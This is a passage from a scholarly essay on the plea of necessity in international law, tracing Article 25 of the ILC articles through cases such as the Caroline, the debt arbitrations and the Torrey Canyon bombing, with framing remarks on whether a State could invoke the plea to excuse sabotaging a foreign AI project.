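# Pleas of necessity in international law: which were accepted, which were rejected, and what the record means for sabotaging AI projects

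## What a plea of necessity is and how it is tested

A plea of necessity is a State's claim that it had to break an international obligation because that was the only way to save an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The State admits the breach and asks a court, or other governments, to excuse it. The plea belongs to the law of State responsibility, which governs what follows when one State wrongs another. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) gives its standard wording. The Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, attached a commentary to each article explaining its reasoning and the precedents behind it. The articles and commentaries also appear in the Commission's yearbook (International Law Commission, 2007). Governments have made this plea, or one close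 to it, over unpaid debts, a seized fishing boat and an abandoned dam. A government that sabotaged another State's AI project and pleaded necessity would have to pass the same tests.

### From breach to excuse

The ILC distinguished primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules are the obligations themselves, such as a promise to share a river or to leave an embassy alone. Secondary rules determine what happens when a State breaks a primary rule, and the ILC's articles deal only with these. Article 25 therefore matters only once some other rule of international law has forbidden an act.

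A State commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation in force for it at the time. Attribution is a separate test because a State can act only through people. Conduct includes failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between States, held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. A responsible State must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation for the injury.

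The International Law Commission recognised six circumstances precluding wrongfulness, which are grounds for not treating a breach of an obligation as wrongful: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. They work much like defences and excuses in a domestic court. The Commission called them "a shield rather than a sword". A State can use one to defend itself against a claim, but not to end its obligations under a treaty.

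In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a system of Danube dams that it had agreed, in a 1977 treaty, to build with Czechoslovakia. In the *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), it pleaded a "state of ecological necessity" before the International Court of Justice. The judges answered that even a successful plea would not have meant that Hungary had kept the treaty or that the treaty had ceased to bind it. Hungary would only have escaped responsibility while the emergency lasted, and afterwards "the duty to comply with treaty obligations revives". If an emergency eases only in part, the duty returns in part. The judges also noted that by pleading necessity, Hungary had implied that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful.

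### The text of Article 25

The ILC drafted Article 25 as a ban with a narrow way out. It opens with the words "Necessity may not be invoked by a State", and an "unless" follows. Under paragraph 1 the act must meet two conditions:

- (a) it is "the only way for the State to safeguard an essential interest", and that interest faces "a grave and imminent peril";
- (b) it "does not seriously impair an essential interest" of the State or States on the other side of the obligation, or of "the international community as a whole".

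Paragraph 2 then rules the plea out "in any case" if:

- (a) the obligation that the State broke leaves no room for such a plea, whether expressly or by implication; or
- (b) "the State has contributed to the situation of necessity".

The International Law Commission deliberately worded the rule in the negative because it feared abuse. Its example was Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, when the German Chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. In *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Manton (2016) considers the fear unfounded. He describes the plea as a safety valve that lets international law give way a little under pressure that might otherwise break it. Whether he is right depends largely on how actual pleas have fared.

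Article 25 is not part of any treaty. Its force comes from customary international law, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that custom recognises necessity as a ground, and that its basic conditions also reflect custom. The General Assembly's legal committee again considered a convention at four meetings in October and November 2025, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary of the session. Speaking there for the United States, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, called the articles useful guidance and acknowledged that governments still hold a range of views on what to do with them.

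The judges in the 1997 case worked from the International Law Commission's 1980 draft, Article 33 of which protected "an essential interest of the State". Article 25 of the 2001 text refers only to "an essential interest", and the Commission explained that this interest may also belong to the international community as a whole. A government claiming to act for all of humanity would have had difficulty relying on the 1980 text. It has a possible argument under the 2001 text, but it cannot cite the 1997 judgment as proof that the wider wording is customary law.

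### The tests in order

A plea of necessity must meet every condition, so failing one defeats it. The ILC did not prescribe an order for testing the conditions, but it makes sense to start with the question that can settle the matter without any argument about the emergency.

1. Is the plea open at all? No State can use it to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law allows no departure, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Some other obligations exclude it expressly, or by their purpose, because their drafters meant them to apply in an emergency.
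2. Was an essential interest at stake? This depends on the circumstances, and the interest need not be the State's survival. The judges in the Danube case had no difficulty in accepting Hungary's concern for its natural environment.
3. Was the peril grave and imminent? The State must establish the danger objectively, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Some uncertainty about the future does not ruin the plea, but mere apprehension will not carry it. "Imminent" ordinarily means close at hand, although a distant danger can qualify if its arrival is already certain and inevitable.
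4. Was the act the only way? One lawful alternative defeats the plea, even a dearer or less convenient one. Alternatives include cooperation with other States or through an international organisation. Nor does the plea cover anything the State did beyond what was strictly necessary.
5. Did the act avoid serious harm to the essential interests of others? The State must consider those to which it owed the obligation, and also the international community as a whole.
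6. Did the State help to bring the emergency about? A substantial contribution bars the plea. An incidental or peripheral one does not.
7. What does the State owe afterwards? It must resume performance as soon and as far as the emergency allows. It may also have to compensate for material loss, a point that the ILC left the States concerned to settle between them.

The fifth test has two versions. Read literally, Article 25 rules out the plea whenever the act seriously harms another State's essential interest, however much good the act did. The International Law Commission's commentary restates the condition as a comparison, in which the interest relied on must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, and not merely in the acting State's view. Suppose a State cuts off a neighbour's main water supply to prevent a nuclear accident that would kill far more people than the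 shortage. The plea fails on the literal reading but may succeed on the comparative one. The judges in the Danube case did not have to choose between the two, because Hungary had already failed on other conditions.

### How necessity differs from other defences

States and commentators sometimes use "necessity" for quite different claims. All but the last of the grounds below come from the ILC's list. The examples for self-defence and countermeasures are invented.

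| Ground | When it applies | Must the other State have done wrong? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Breaking an obligation is the only way to save an essential interest from grave and imminent peril | No | Hungary's halt to the Danube dams (the plea failed) |
| Self-defence | The State responds to an armed attack within the limits of the UN Charter | Yes | A State fires on the artillery that is shelling its towns |
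| Countermeasure | The State answers a prior breach, without force, to make the other State stop and repair the injury | Yes | A State suspends landing rights for a neighbour that has broken their aviation treaty |
| Distress | An official has no other reasonable way to save his or her own life, or lives in his or her care | No | British naval vessels entered Icelandic waters in 1975, for shelter from severe weather by London's account |
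| Force majeure | An irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible | No | Greece could not give back a French company's lighthouse after enemy action had destroyed it |
| Military necessity | A particular rule of the law of war contains its own exception for military need | No | An army destroys enemy property because the war imperatively demands it |

Necessity differs from force majeure because it involves a choice. A government in an economic crisis that could still pay its debts, though only with terrible hardship, does not face a material impossibility, so of the two it can plead only necessity. Distress also involves a choice, at least formally, but it concerns an individual official and the lives in that person's charge. Wider emergencies fall under necessity. The rule against self-inflicted emergencies is also stricter for necessity. A State cannot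 plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation, whereas it loses force majeure and distress only if the situation is "due" to its own conduct.

Military necessity is the idea most easily confused with the plea of necessity, because of its name, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns against mixing up the two. States made the law of war for emergencies, so a commander who breaks one of its rules cannot rely on a general excuse of necessity, only on exceptions in the rule itself. Self-defence also has its own law, and a State that acts within it does not breach the ban on force in the first place. Whether necessity can ever excuse armed force is a separate dispute.

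The contrast with countermeasures has the largest practical consequences. A State may take countermeasures only against a State that has breached an obligation owed to it. Necessity, according to the International Law Commission (ILC), does not depend on the prior conduct of the State harmed by the act, which may have breached no obligation at all. This helps to explain why the conditions are so tight, and why the ILC kept open the question of compensation, since otherwise a State could protect itself at the expense of one that had done nothing wrong. It also explains why the plea appeals to a government alarmed by a foreign AI project. If the project breaches no international obligation, the government cannot lawfully take countermeasures, but a plea of necessity is at least conceivable.

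### Who must prove the plea, and who decides

A State that complains of a breach must first prove that the breach happened and that the other State committed it. The burden of proof then passes to the State that pleads necessity, because, as the International Law Commission (ILC) reasoned, often only that State knows the facts that might excuse it. The ILC did not try to regulate how much proof is enough.

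A State that pleads necessity is also "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions, as the International Court of Justice held in 1997. Hungary had to prove at least that a real, grave and imminent peril existed in 1989 and that its measures were the only possible response. Both sides filed extensive scientific evidence, but the Court declined to decide whose was better, because Hungary's uncertainty about the dams could not by itself establish a peril. Under this rule, a State that acts against a new technology it fears will lose its plea if the evidence shows only that serious experts disagree about the danger.

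A court can test a plea of necessity only if it has jurisdiction, which in international law depends on the consent of the States involved. When Canada seized a Spanish fishing boat on the high seas and said that it had to act to stop overfishing, Spain sued, and in 1998 the ICJ found that it had no power to hear the case. Other disputes never reach a judge. The plea can then be judged only by how other governments react, and their reactions can be hard to interpret.

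### When has a plea been "accepted"?

The International Law Commission summed up its precedents by observing that courts and States had accepted the plea "in principle, or at least not rejected" it. That formula covers victories, defeats and silence alike. Four labels keep them apart:

- Upheld: a court or tribunal accepted the plea, at least in part, on the facts.
- Tolerated: no court judged the act, and other States let it pass.
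- Accepted in principle only: the judges recognised that such a plea is possible, but it failed on the facts.
- Undecided: a State raised the plea, or could have raised it, and nobody ruled on it or settled it.

In an invented case, State A has promised State B by treaty to take no more than a fixed share of a river. One summer the cooling system of a reactor in A fails, and for nine days A takes nearly all the water while B's crops die. The case could then receive any of four labels. If B sues and the tribunal finds that A met every condition, the plea is upheld. If B makes no claim and no other government objects, the act is tolerated. If the tribunal agrees that customary law recognises necessity but finds that A could have hired emergency pumps at greater expense, the plea is accepted in principle only. If B sues in a court that turns out to lack jurisdiction and the dispute continues,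 the plea is undecided.

The first ending is the only one in which someone tested A's conduct against the conditions and found in A's favour, though an advocate for A could describe the first three as "accepted" without quite lying. In the second, B may have kept quiet because it wanted A's help with something else. In the third, A lost and must pay for the crops.

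## The Caroline and other claims of necessity before 1945

Most of the precedents behind Article 25 are older than the United Nations, and governments argued many of them in letters rather than in court. Whether one of these incidents supports a modern plea depends on what the acting State pleaded, what the other side conceded, and what anyone decided.

It can be hard to tell whether a State was pleading necessity, because "necessary" is also an ordinary word. Russia's foreign minister wrote of "absolute necessity" after a cruiser had seized British sealing ships in 1892, but he also likened the seizures to force majeure and self-defence. Concessions are often better evidence, because a State that admits the rule while complaining of its own injury is arguing against its own interest. Decisions are rare, and a settlement does not show that the governments agreed on the law, since they may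 have settled only to get their money or a quiet border.

### The Caroline, 1837 to 1842

In 1837 rebels in Canada rose against British rule, and sympathisers in New York used an American steamboat, the Caroline, to ferry men and supplies to them across the Niagara River. That December, although Britain and the United States were at peace, a British force crossed into New York, boarded the boat, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. The raid caused American casualties.

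Britain explained the raid as self-defence and self-preservation. Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, doubted that the boat had ever put Britain's existence at risk. The argument lasted more than four years. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the Secretary of State, wrote to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster added that the act had to stay within the limits of that necessity. The only-way test still requires both that a state had no other course and that it did no more than the emergency called for.

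Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to Washington in 1842 to settle several disputes, did not dispute Webster's formula. He accepted that States must respect the inviolability of one another's territory, but said that "a strong overpowering necessity" could suspend the rule and that the British had faced one. He also regretted that Britain had not immediately explained the raid and apologised for it. Webster let the complaint drop without accepting that the raid had met his test. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, a 2012 law-journal article, writes that the two sides agreed on the principles and, in effect, agreed to disagree about whether Britain had followed them.

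In the Caroline affair, Britain claimed an excuse and Webster conceded for the United States that such an excuse could exist, but nobody ruled on whether the facts supported it. The plea is therefore undecided, and a lawyer who cites it as accepted overstates what Webster conceded.

Lawyers also disagree about what Britain was pleading. Many treat Webster's letter as the classic test for self-defence, especially for force that a State uses before an attack arrives, and Webster himself wrote of self-defence throughout. The International Law Commission nevertheless classed the case as one that "really involved the plea of necessity", because the law on the use of force then had quite a different basis. Sloane agrees. In the 1830s international law did not generally forbid States to go to war, so there was no ban to which self-defence could be an exception. The raid was also hardly anticipatory,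 because the boat was already making its runs. The case also fits necessity because the people supplying the rebels were private citizens, and Britain invaded the territory of a State that had not attacked it.

Manton goes too far in rejecting both readings. He argues that if no rule forbade force, necessity had nothing to excuse either, and that the British chose their words carefully mainly because they were answering a powerful State. The law of the time may have left States free to declare war, but neither government treated the raid as an act of war. Both described it as a violation of territory in peacetime, which needed an excuse, and they agreed on how strict the test for that excuse was.

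### Food, an embargo and the Crown's lawyer

Two older incidents are better evidence than the Caroline in one respect. Britain was the injured State in both, and its Advocate General, Herbert Jenner, thought the other side was right.

In 1829 Mexico expected an attack by a Spanish fleet preparing in Havana. It forbade ships to leave its ports so that no news would reach the Spaniards, and it held a British vessel, the Chichester, under this embargo. Britain objected, but Jenner advised the British government that every nation's first duty was to preserve itself, and that the embargo was the only measure that could have kept the information from the enemy.

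In 1832 Portugal was fighting a rebellion and took property from British residents to feed its troops, despite a treaty obliging it to protect that property. The British consul in Lisbon reported that a Portuguese minister claimed the right to do so "under the plea of necessity". This is one of the few early incidents in which the plea appears by name. Jenner again sided with the foreign government. He wrote that treaties were not of "so stubborn and unbending a nature" that they could never give way, but that the need had to be imminent and urgent, and the measures indispensable to the State's safety, "and even to the very existence of the State".

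Jenner's opinions show what a careful lawyer of the period thought lawful, but they were advice to his own government, not admissions to Mexico or Portugal. "Tolerated" is the best label for both incidents, though it rests almost wholly on what Jenner wrote. Sloane calls the advice perhaps the nearest thing to an affirmative precedent before 1997.

Jenner cited Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist whose *Law of Nations* appeared in 1758, and Vattel had built on Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf. Grotius wrote in 1625 that a person in desperate need could use someone else's property, but only after trying every other way of getting relief. The person could not take from an owner in equal need, and had to return the property or pay for it where possible. Pufendorf added in 1672 that the danger must not be the taker's own fault, and that nobody may destroy another person's property to save something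 worth less. Vattel applied the idea directly to States and required that the act be their only means. Earlier versions of most of the conditions in Article 25 appear in these three writers' work.

Arbitrators applied these conditions in the case of the Neptune in 1797. Britain, short of food and at war with France, had seized an American ship's cargo of foodstuffs bound for French ports. It paid the invoice price plus ten per cent. The owners wanted the higher price they would have got in France, and their claim went to a commission under the Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States. William Pinkney, one of the commissioners, quoted Grotius and accepted that extreme necessity could justify such a seizure. He rejected the plea because Britain could have attracted food by other means, such as bounties to traders. He thought Britain would have owed the market price even if the plea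 had succeeded. A second commissioner, John Trumbull, also found that Britain had not exhausted its alternatives, and many later pleas have failed for the same reason.

### Germany's invasion of Belgium, 1914

The plea got its bad name from governments that accepted no conditions on it. Germany had promised by treaty to respect Belgium's neutrality. When it invaded in 1914, its Chancellor told the Reichstag that Germany was under threat and that necessity knows no law, but he admitted that the invasion was contrary to international law. He later dismissed the treaty as a scrap of paper. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist whose 1980 report laid the ground for Article 25, listed many similar claims, including those made for Austria's annexation of Kraków in 1846, Japan's occupation of Korea in 1904 and Italy's annexation of Ethiopia in 1936.

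Manton denies that these were legal pleas. Before the law restricted war, he says, a government that called its war necessary was giving a political reason, not a legal one. Where a treaty did forbid the invasion, as in Belgium's case, he argues that a government claiming a necessity no one else may review is rejecting the law rather than making a case under it. The second point is stronger, and the Nuremberg tribunal took the same line when it rejected the defendants' argument that Germany alone could decide whether it needed to invade Norway and Denmark.

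Still, dismissing the worst cases as politics makes the plea's history look better than it was. In 1914 the German Chancellor admitted a breach of a binding treaty and offered a grave danger as his excuse, which are the basic elements of a plea of necessity. His claim is better counted as a very bad plea than left out. Even if Germany's fears had been well founded, the invasion destroyed the independence that the treaty protected, and few harms to another State's essential interests are more serious. No court ruled on the claim, so its status is formally undecided, but Belgium resisted by force and conceded nothing.

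### States that could not pay

The next group of cases concerns debts. The parties usually called the plea force majeure, but it was really one of necessity because the debtor had a choice.

Two awards of 1905 come closest to accepting a plea of necessity. Both came from a commission hearing French claims against Venezuela after its civil war of 1898 to 1902. In the first, a French railway company sought money that the government owed it. Umpire Plumley rejected the claim on the ground that Venezuela's "own preservation was paramount" and that its treasury was empty or could cover only the war. In the second, Venezuela had granted another French company a concession on the Orinoco, on land that Colombia also claimed. Plumley found that the concession had become a serious national danger and that Venezuela could cancel it, but only if it paid compensation.

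Manton counts both awards as accepted pleas. Sloane reads the railway award as considering the old idea of necessity and rejecting it. Plumley's words on the railway debt fit Manton's reading better, since he excused the debtor for spending what it had on survival. But both awards are doubtful examples of an upheld plea, if they count at all, because an empty treasury comes close to material impossibility, and paying for a cancelled concession looks much like ordinary compensation for expropriation.

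In the much clearer Russian Indemnity award of 1912, the tribunal accepted necessity in principle but rejected the Ottoman Empire's plea. The treaty that ended the Empire's war with Russia obliged it to pay for Russia's losses. It paid the principal years late and refused to pay interest for the delay, citing insurrections, wars and financial trouble before the arbitrators. Russia conceded that a treaty obligation may give way if keeping it would endanger a State's very existence. The tribunal agreed, and accepted that the Empire's finances had been in the gravest difficulty from 1881 to 1902. But it found that the Empire could have borrowed the interest, about six million francs, and that paying it would not imperil the Empire's existence "or seriously compromise its internal and external situation".

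The International Law Commission also relied on the Forests of Rhodope, a dispute that came before the Council of the League of Nations in 1934. An arbitrator had ordered Bulgaria to pay Greece 475,000 gold leva plus interest. Bulgaria said that it meant to pay but could not afford to do so in cash, and it hoped that the two countries could agree on another method. Greece agreed. The Commission, following Ago, took this to show that both governments recognised financial necessity as a reason for paying in a different form. That reads too much into the incident, because Bulgaria never pleaded necessity and Greece only agreed to another form of payment. Sloane, who doubts the plea's standing in custom, and Manton, who defends it, both find the incident unconvincing. It counts as undecided and has little weight as a precedent.

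The fullest statement of the plea came in Société commerciale de Belgique, the last case before the war. A Belgian company was building railways for Greece, which paid it in bonds. Greece defaulted in 1932, after the world financial crisis, and the company won arbitral awards that Greece did not pay. Belgium took the claim to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, which gave judgment in 1939.

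Jean Youpis, counsel for Greece, argued that a government that cannot both pay its creditors and keep its essential public services running may suspend or reduce the payments. He said that some writers called this force majeure and others a state of necessity, but they meant the same thing. Belgium's counsel replied that his government "would no doubt be in agreement" on the principle. The judges held that the awards were final and that Greece's capacity to pay was outside the case.

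The Commission concluded that the Court had "implicitly accepted the basic principle" on which the parties agreed. Sloane thinks this reading is strained, and he is right about the judges, who only declined to go into the question. He is less persuasive when he plays down the Belgian concession as a single remark from a long record, because Belgium was the creditor and was responding in open court to a clear statement of the rule. Belgium conceded the principle, though the plea's label remains undecided. It added, and Greece did not dispute, that inability to pay could suspend the debt but never cancel it.

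### Does Article 25 state customary law?

The International Law Commission concluded from this material and later incidents that "on balance" practice and decisions support the plea under very limited conditions. Sloane disagrees and makes three main objections.

He first objects that the authorities for the rule are circular. The ICJ declared the plea customary in 1997, citing only the Commission's draft. The Commission then cited the ICJ in support of its final text, and in 2004 the ICJ cited that text and its own earlier statement. The ICJ never examined what States had done. He also argues that the old cases protected a State only when its existence was in danger, not whenever an "essential interest" was, and that the old lawyers never weighed one State's interests against another's, which Article 25 requires.

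The objection about a State's existence can be checked against what the States concerned were trying to protect.

| Incident | What the State was protecting | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Neptune, 1797 | Britain's food supply | Accepted in principle only |
| The Chichester, 1829 | Mexico's defence against a Spanish fleet | Tolerated |
| British property in Portugal, 1832 | Supplies for troops fighting a rebellion | Tolerated |
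| The Caroline, 1837 | British rule in Canada | Undecided |
| Venezuelan railway and Orinoco awards, 1905 | A war budget; peace with Colombia | Upheld on Manton's reading; Sloane disputes the first |
| Russian Indemnity, 1912 | Ottoman finances | Accepted in principle only |
| Belgium, 1914 | Germany's security, by its own account | Undecided |
| Forests of Rhodope, 1934 | Bulgaria's finances | Undecided |
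| Société commerciale de Belgique, 1939 | Greece's public services | Undecided |

Few of these States were about to disappear, and Manton makes this central to his reply to Sloane. He argues that when governments spoke of self-preservation, they meant interests of great importance. The American jurist Ellery Stowell had remarked in 1921 that nobody really knows what endangers a State's existence. The texts support Manton's reading. Jenner wrote of the State's safety "and even" its existence, which makes existence the extreme case rather than the minimum. The arbitrators of 1912 asked whether payment would endanger the Ottoman Empire's existence or seriously compromise its situation, and Greece relied on both halves of that sentence in 1939. Sloane can fairly answer that Greece's lawyer said in his closing argument that the State's very existence was at stake. But the lawyer had also based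 his argument on public services, and Belgium agreed to that version.

Sloane is also inconsistent about the threshold, saying in one place that the early incidents required a threat to the State's security and in another that only a threat to its existence was enough. The first standard fairly describes the Chichester and the Caroline, but the second is stricter than most of the evidence supports.

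He also suggests that the Ottoman Empire would probably have had a sound defence in 1912 under Article 25. This seems wrong on his own account of the award, because the arbitrators found that the Empire could have borrowed the money. Its plea would therefore also have failed the only-way test, and the stricter language about existence made less difference to the result than he implies.

His objection about weighing interests is partly sound. None of these arbitrators or diplomats weighed one State's essential interests against another's in the way the Commission's commentary requires. But the writers they drew on were familiar with the idea. Grotius denied a right of necessity against an owner in equal need, and Pufendorf's rule against destroying the more valuable thing is in effect a comparison of interests.

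Manton largely concedes the circularity and accepts that the ICJ proved nothing by citing the Commission. He tries to supply the missing proof himself, counting what States said in litigation as practice. In the Wimbledon case of 1923, which arose when Germany barred a British ship carrying munitions from the Kiel Canal, the French agent remarked that Germany had not pleaded necessity, and the Italian agent recognised the plea but denied that the facts supported it. Manton also cites research by Anthea Roberts, who found that the ICJ usually relies on the practice of fewer than a dozen States when it recognises a custom.

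The older record barely meets that low standard. The clearest concessions came from a few governments, nearly all European. Tribunals did not take the rule for granted even after the Commission had drafted it. In 1990 the arbitrators in the Rainbow Warrior case between New Zealand and France called the draft article "controversial" and quoted their president's published view that no general defence of necessity existed. Four years later a tribunal hearing a Libyan company's claim against Burundi declined to say whether the Commission had been right to codify the rule. But Sloane's argument depends on governments having denied the principle when an opponent relied on it, and in the disputes before 1945 they usually replied that the facts did not fit.

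The Commission's "on balance" judgment is about right for the core of the rule, that a State in extreme danger could be excused for a breach if it had no other way out. The precise wording of Article 25 has less support. For instance, Grotius, Vattel, Pinkney in 1797 and Plumley in the Orinoco award all expected the State to pay if it could, whereas the Commission left compensation for the States to settle. The newest words, which refer to "the international community as a whole", have the weakest support, because every State in the table was protecting itself and none claimed to act for that community.

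## The Torrey Canyon and other emergency acts that no court ruled on

In March 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, a foreign oil tanker, outside British territorial waters to keep the oil off its beaches. The International Law Commission treats the bombing as a modern precedent for the plea of necessity, although Britain did not plead necessity or give any other legal reason. No State protested, and in 1969 governments adopted a treaty that let coastal States take similar measures. Three other emergency measures, over seals, fish and trade with Northern Ireland, met more resistance, but no court ruled on them either.

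### The wreck and the bombing

On 18 March 1967 the Torrey Canyon ran onto the Seven Stones, a reef 15 miles west of Land's End. The ship flew the Liberian flag and belonged to the American company Union Oil. BP had chartered it to bring about 118,000 tons of crude oil from Kuwait to Wales. Oil escaped at once, and the Royal Navy began spraying it with detergent within twelve hours, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law*.

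By Monday 20 March the oil covered more than 100 square miles of sea. Denis Healey, the Defence Secretary, told the House of Commons that the rocks had certainly holed three of the ship's compartments and probably seven more. An MP asked whether the government would consider burning the oil where it lay. Healey replied that the ship was "on the high seas" and that Britain could not set fire to it until the owners agreed, according to Hansard (1967), the official record of Parliament.

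Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, later described three options, according to Hansard for 10 April. The best was to pump the oil into other ships, but the tanker's pumps no longer worked. Moving the 90,000 tons still aboard would have taken weeks or months of calm weather, and any spark could have blown up the ship. The second was to refloat the tanker, which a Dutch salvage firm and the Navy's chief salvage officer both thought possible. The spring tides would peak on 27 and 28 March. The third was to set the ship on fire, but a tanker that caught fire in the Persian Gulf had burned for more than two months and consumed only about half its oil.

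Ministers chose to try refloating the ship. On Tuesday 21 March an explosion on board killed the head of the salvage team, and rough weather later that week made it impossible to lay demolition charges. On Sunday 26 March gales broke the ship in two, releasing a second large quantity of oil. By the end of Monday the ship lay in three pieces, and nobody expected to tow it away.

At ten on Tuesday morning, aircraft tried and failed to ignite oil that had already spilled. According to Hansard for 4 April, Harold Wilson, the Prime Minister, called bombing the wreck "a great gamble" because the bombs might have released up to 90,000 more tons of oil without burning any of it. Naval aircraft attacked the wreck at four that afternoon, at low water. They dropped forty-two 1,000 lb bombs, according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia. The oil caught fire, and RAF aircraft dropped aviation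 fuel to keep it burning. When the fire died down, pilots bombed the wreck again on each of the next two days.

Reconnaissance flights later found every tank open and empty. Jenkins told MPs that the attacks had destroyed almost all the remaining oil, but he gave no figure for the spill of 26 March, so his numbers do not show how much the fire consumed. The Penwith Local History Group's *On this Day 18th March 1967* estimates that about 15 per cent of the cargo came ashore in Cornwall. Oil also reached northern France. The detergent did lasting damage too. Oiled shores took five to eight years to recover naturally, and those that also received detergent took nine to ten, according to *Torrey Canyon*, an account by Cedre, a French centre that studies water pollution.

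On Monday 20 March, John Nott, the MP for the nearest stretch of mainland coast, had urged Wilson to burn the ship. He thought salvage was hopeless because nobody had refloated a ship from the Seven Stones for about sixty years, and he distrusted the salvors' optimism because they stood to earn a huge reward. He may have been right, but the delay he criticised helped Britain's legal position. Britain's own expert still hoped to save the ship on 20 March. By 28 March, when Britain was bombing it, the ship was a broken wreck, salvage had failed and pumping had proved impracticable, which roughly meets the only-way test.

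### Which rules the bombing may have broken

A ship on the high seas is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the State whose flag it flies. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas had restated that rule, and its exceptions, such as the one for piracy, did not cover a leaking tanker. Liberia could therefore have complained that Britain had destroyed a Liberian ship. The United States could have complained about the loss of an American company's property. The Spectator (1967) raised a separate doubt about whether a foreign owner could claim compensation under English law, or whether the government could call the bombing an "act of State".

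The bombing may not have broken any rule. Elystan Morgan, a Labour MP, argued that international law and foreign opinion would treat bombing a ship on a reef and bombing a wreck as totally different things. The owners may also have agreed to the bombing in the end. In the week before it, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, representatives of the owners of the ship and its cargo did not object to the plan to refloat the ship. That was not consent to bombing, and only in the following week did government lawyers and the owners' solicitors discuss liability for setting the ship on fire. Even if Union Oil agreed, it could waive only its own claim to the property, not Liberia's rights over a Liberian ship.

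The Commission notes that the British government gave no legal justification for its action and said only that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first. According to Hansard for 4 April, when an MP asked what thought ministers had given to the legal implications, Wilson referred him to a government paper and to his own statement of the same day. In that statement, he said the reef's position outside British waters had not deterred the government from any action it considered right. Under questioning, he added that considerations of international law had never inhibited it.

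Wilson's remarks come close to the opposite of a plea of necessity, because he said that the rule would not have stopped him, rather than that the law excused him. They are also hard to reconcile with Healey's answer of 20 March, which treated the owners' consent as essential. Sir Keith Joseph, speaking for the Opposition, suspected that ministers had felt bound by the law from the beginning and were boasting to cover it up. David Owen, a Labour MP and later Foreign Secretary, objected to the idea that a country could flout international law because its own shores were affected.

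Britain would probably have had a good plea if it had made one. Its coast was an essential interest, the danger was visible from the air, and most of the conditions in Article 25 concern facts, which were favourable on 28 March. The plea would have been weaker on two points. Cooperation with other States counts as an alternative, and according to Hansard for 7 April, Britain did not approach the US Embassy about pressing the owners to abandon the ship. By the time of the bombing, however, it is hard to see what the US government could have offered. Nott also showed that ministers had ignored warnings. In May 1966 another tanker had left eight square miles of oil off the Isles of Scilly, and local councils had asked for emergency teams to deal with such spills. Britain had prepared badly, but it did nothing to cause the accident, so its contribution was peripheral.

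### What the silence shows

The Commission relies on the fact that no State protested, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. In its 2018 conclusions on customary international law, the Commission said that a failure to react over time may be evidence that States accept a practice as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction.

The bombing seems to fit. It was public, and television crews covered the disaster. Liberia and the United States had obvious grounds for complaint, and every other country with a merchant fleet had reason to worry about coastal States bombing ships at sea. They also had a forum for complaints, because the council of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation (IMCO), the UN agency for shipping, held a special meeting on the disaster on 4 and 5 May 1967. According to Hansard, the council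 set up a legal committee to consider the problems.

It is unclear what the silent governments accepted, because Britain had made no legal claim. Some may have thought that a wreck no longer had its flag's protection, that the owners had consented, or that a coastal State already had a right to protect itself from a shipping accident offshore. Any of these beliefs would explain their silence, even if they did not accept necessity as a defence.

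Some governments may have stayed silent without thinking about the law at all. The ship was already lost, and Britain's bombs had removed a danger to its neighbours too. On 31 March the British government notified the owners' lawyers that it would claim damages, and a minister explained in NZPA-Reuter's *Tanker Action* that the claim would rest on the negligence of the master and crew. Any protest by Liberia or the United States would have been on behalf of a ship that had just polluted a friendly country's beaches. Silence is much better evidence that a State accepts an act as lawful when the State has lost something it wanted to keep.

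Sloane calls the Commission's general formula, that States accepted the plea "or at least" did not reject it, "hardly a robust affirmation" of custom. That criticism is especially strong for the Torrey Canyon. The silence is fair evidence that governments in 1967 would not condemn a coastal State for destroying a wreck that was spilling oil onto its shores, once other methods had failed. The bombing should be classed as tolerated, because the silence is poor evidence that governments accepted a general excuse for breaking any rule in any emergency.

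### How the emergency became an ordinary rule

Wilson told MPs that "the old concept of territorial waters is not enough" and that Britain would press for any necessary changes in international law. The result was the International Convention relating to Intervention on the High Seas in Cases of Oil Pollution Casualties, which a conference in Brussels adopted in November 1969.

The convention gives a coastal State a right to act beyond its territorial waters after a collision, stranding or similar accident. The State may take the measures necessary to deal with "grave and imminent danger" to its coastline from oil, if it can reasonably expect major harmful consequences. It must first consult the other States affected, particularly the flag State, and notify people whose interests its measures are likely to harm. In extreme urgency it may act without doing either. Its measures must be proportionate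 to the actual or threatened damage, and it must pay for any harm it causes by going beyond what is reasonably necessary.

Much of this resembles a plea of necessity, but under the convention a State that bombs another party's tanker within these limits commits no breach, so it needs no excuse. It must show that the measure was necessary and proportionate, but not that bombing was the only way. A State that stays within the limits also owes nothing under the convention, whereas Article 25 leaves the question of payment open.

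The convention also leaves less room for the plea. Its drafters decided what a State may do in such an emergency, so a State that had time for the consultation but skipped it could hardly plead necessity.

The treaty does not show whether the law already excused Britain. A State may want a clear right in advance even if it could have found an excuse afterwards, and shipowners and flag States also gain from knowing the limits. The treaty's drafters could have wanted the same text whether they thought the bombing lawful, excusable or plainly illegal.

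### Russia's ban on sealing, 1893

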